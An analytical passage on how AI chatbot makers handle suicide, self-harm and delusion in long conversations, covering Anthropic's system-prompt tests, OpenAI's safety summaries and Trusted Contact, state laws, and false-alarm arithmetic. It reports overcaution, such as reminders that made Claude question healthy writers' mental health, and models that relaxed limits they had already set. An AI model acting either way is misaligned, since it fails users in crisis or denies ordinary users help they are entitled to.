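Changing a model's system prompt, its standing instructions, is much cheaper than retraining it and had a large effect in Anthropic's own tests. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested several models without a system prompt and with the one used on Claude.ai. Its policy experts wrote descriptions of users in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.6 played those users. A conversation counted as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

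| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Several turns, no system prompt | Several turns, Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's share of failed conversations from 40% to 6%. Anthropic had used the same remedy for Fable 5 after finding some regressions in its responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm.

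Having more chances to fail can't by itself explain the gap between the first two columns, unless the conversations were long. At a constant failure rate of 0.7% per reply, it would take about 73 replies for 40% of conversations to contain a failure. But the simulated users also tried to steer the model gradually toward harm, so their messages may have been harder to handle than the single prompts.

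The samples were probably small, since a 95% margin of 14 points corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. With that many, even Fable 5's perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The scores also can't show whether Claude has improved since 2025, because Anthropic has updated its tests since then. Anthropic reported 86% for Opus 4.5 on its multi-turn test in 2025, well above the 2026 scores without a system prompt, but this doesn't mean that the newer models are worse.

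Anthropic's policy experts reviewed transcripts across several kinds of risk and found failures that the scores leave out. The model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, or helped before establishing what the user intended. These failures were not pervasive, and the system prompt reduced them, but Anthropic wrote that maintaining a judgment over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement." Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the new model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

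Transluce's findings are less favorable to safeguards added around a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their developer interfaces. It found that, apart from the banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. The larger effect Anthropic measured may partly reflect its choice of test. Anthropic revised the system prompt to correct weaknesses its own reviewers had found, so the prompt should do better on Anthropic's criteria than on someone else's.

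A system prompt may also lose influence as a conversation grows. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder is meant to counter this by repeating instructions next to the user's latest message. In laboratory tests, repeating instructions often restored compliance, but the tests did not involve people in crisis.

The reminder also drew complaints from Claude users, who said online in 2025 that the chatbot had turned cold partway through a long conversation, or had started to question their mental health while they were working on a novel or a technical project. The software apparently inserted the reminder because of the conversation's length, whether or not the user seemed unwell. These complaints can't show how common the problem was or how many people the reminder helped. But if length alone triggers a mental health warning, it will affect many healthy users who have a lot to write.

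### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, because system prompts and standard reminders don't include what a particular person wrote last week. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long it should affect replies.

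OpenAI tested the notes with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, on cases where the risk was spread across separate conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again gave no starting rates, but by the same reasoning as before, they could have been at most 72% and 66%.

A safety summary could make starting a new conversation a better remedy by carrying over the person's warning signs without the chatbot's earlier bad replies. But a poorly written summary could repeat a delusion as though it were true, as may have happened in Aquilina and colleagues' experiment.

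OpenAI's ratings suggest that the notes are usually relevant but sometimes inaccurate. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that most notes had a small flaw or, if the lowest rating is 1, that about one in six notes got that rating and the rest were perfect. The second possibility would be far worse for a novelist whose note records a character's suicidal thoughts as their own.

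The notes also raise a privacy problem, because they keep some of the most sensitive things a person has written. Someone who starts a new conversation may reasonably expect to leave the old one behind. OpenAI limits what the notes cover, but did not specify in its announcement how long it keeps them or whether users can read, correct or delete them. Restricting deletion may be justified, since a person planning violence could delete the warning. But users can't correct a false note if they don't know it exists.

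The notes would probably not have helped Martin, who felt well and had stopped taking his tablets, because OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A delusion like Allan Brooks's might not have triggered a note either.

### Other models, breaks and other people

OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations from other ChatGPT models to ones it considers safer. This could help immediately, but if the new model also receives the old replies, the benefit depends largely on whether it can recover from them. Only some models did so in the stock-trading experiments.

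It is hard to tell how much routing has helped, because OpenAI introduced it at around the same time as the October model, wider access to hotlines and reminders to take breaks. The 65% drop in poor responses on suicide and self-harm could reflect any combination of these changes. To measure the effect of routing alone, OpenAI could generate replies from both models to the same messages and have clinicians compare them.

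Trusted Contact relies on a person outside the conversation. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no chat details.

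OpenAI announced the feature without any results because the rollout was only starting. Unlike a better chatbot reply, it can bring in a friend who can visit, call a doctor or stay overnight. But it protects only people who enrolled before a crisis, and users can remove their contact at any time. Martin would probably have removed his sister as his contact by the time he believed she was sending him signals through the radio. The alert also covers only self-harm, so a delusion that didn't involve self-harm would not trigger it.

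OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and alerts them by email, text message or push notification if its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. It does not give parents access to the conversations. The alerts could help a family that doesn't know a child is struggling, though a teenager can avoid them by using an unlinked account.

**Ending the conversation.** In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations, mainly to deal with persistent abuse. It told the models not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The Raines have asked the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods. That would stop a run of unsafe replies, but it could leave a person alone at a dangerous moment. Transferring the person to a human crisis worker would avoid this,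 if one were available and the person agreed.

**Keeping minors out.** Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, after a short period with a daily time limit. This is the most drastic of the product changes, and it depends least on how a model behaves late in a long conversation. It can fail if the company misjudges someone's age, and it does nothing for adults. Its benefit also depends on what teenagers do instead, since some may spend more time with friends and others may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

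### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of use and at least every three hours during continued use. SB 243 requires a similar notice every three hours, with a reminder to take a break, for users the company knows are minors.

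Both laws were written for chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, so people may dispute how far they apply to a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT. Other states have followed. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review published by an app company, Moen (2026) counted three states with laws on how chatbots respond in a crisis.

A notice every three hours does little about decline over long conversations. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, about 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. At one exchange a minute, a user would reach that point in six minutes, almost three hours before the first notice. The notice has no effect on the model's next reply unless it also enters the context window. If the user takes a ten-minute break and returns to the same conversation, the model still has the same history.

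Telling users that a chatbot is not human may not help with a delusional spiral either. Brooks knew he was using an AI product, and many of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied saw the chatbot as a conscious AI, a belief that is compatible with its not being human.

The notices are more promising for a user whose state is getting worse. If Martin has been awake for four nights and a notice prompts him to go to bed, it may help him more than a slightly better reply would. A break could also improve the replies if the product then started a new conversation, as Microsoft did when it cleared Bing's context after five exchanges. The product would need to carry over any warning signs from the old conversation.

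Crisis protocols address a more serious danger, but they don't always work. Moen describes a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. The test was small and covered only one product, but the banner should appear every time.

From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to report each year on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A higher count could mean that a chatbot recognizes distress better, that more users are in distress, or that it shows hotline numbers to people who don't need them. A high count also doesn't rule out dangerous replies, as the dispute in the Raine case shows. Regulators would learn more about long conversations from the share of replies to people at risk that were unsafe, broken down by how far into the conversation the replies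 came.

### False alarms and people who are helped

Stronger safeguards will sometimes treat a healthy person as ill. Someone who is grieving, writing fiction about suicide or worried about a friend may get a hotline number when they wanted an answer. Someone who is having suicidal thoughts may stop confiding in the chatbot if it responds with a standard warning or threatens to alert a relative, which could leave them worse off if they have nobody else to tell. Some users seem to benefit from these products, such as the severely lonely students in China who became less lonely while using Replika.

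Because few users are in crisis, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a company checks a million users in a week, of whom 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. If human reviewers then dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones, 1,215 correct alerts and 499 false ones would remain.

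How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. Seven unnecessary hotline banners for every useful one may be acceptable, since a user can ignore a banner. The same ratio would be much harder to defend for messages to relatives, which is a good reason for OpenAI to have people review each alert before sending it.

Heavy users face more false alarms for the same reason that they face more unsafe replies. These errors may also cluster. For example, the system may repeatedly flag a novelist's book because it has a dark plot.

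Developers' tests suggest that models rarely refuse harmless requests outright. In Anthropic's test of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 refused none without a system prompt and 0.45% with the Claude.ai prompt. That increase is small given that the prompt cut failed conversations from 40% to 6%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, so making a model safer doesn't always make it refuse more harmless requests.

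OpenAI also compared replies in everyday chats with and without safety summaries and found no meaningful user preference. This is reassuring for most users, but the average could hide a bad experience for the few whose summaries are wrong. A better test would ask those users specifically which replies they prefer.

A reply can also be unhelpful without being a refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 told Sterna and colleagues' fictional man to step away from the chatbot after one bad night, and that reply would have passed a test that only counted refusals. But a chatbot can intervene without abandoning the user, as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant often did with Lee in Nicholls and colleagues' test. Intervening this way seems much less likely to drive someone away than suddenly changing tone.

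In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts that covers ordinary stress and relationship problems as well as emergencies. Most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Tests made up only of emergencies can't show whether a chatbot intervenes too often, because intervention is always the right answer.

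The same gap exists for long conversations. Anthropic measures refusal rates for harmless requests on single messages, so the rates don't show how Claude treats a healthy person 300 turns into writing a novel. Researchers could test this by asking the same harmless question at turn 1 and turn 301 and counting unnecessary warnings as well as refusals. Without that test, a developer could make a chatbot look safer in long conversations by having it treat everyone who writes a lot as if they were unwell.
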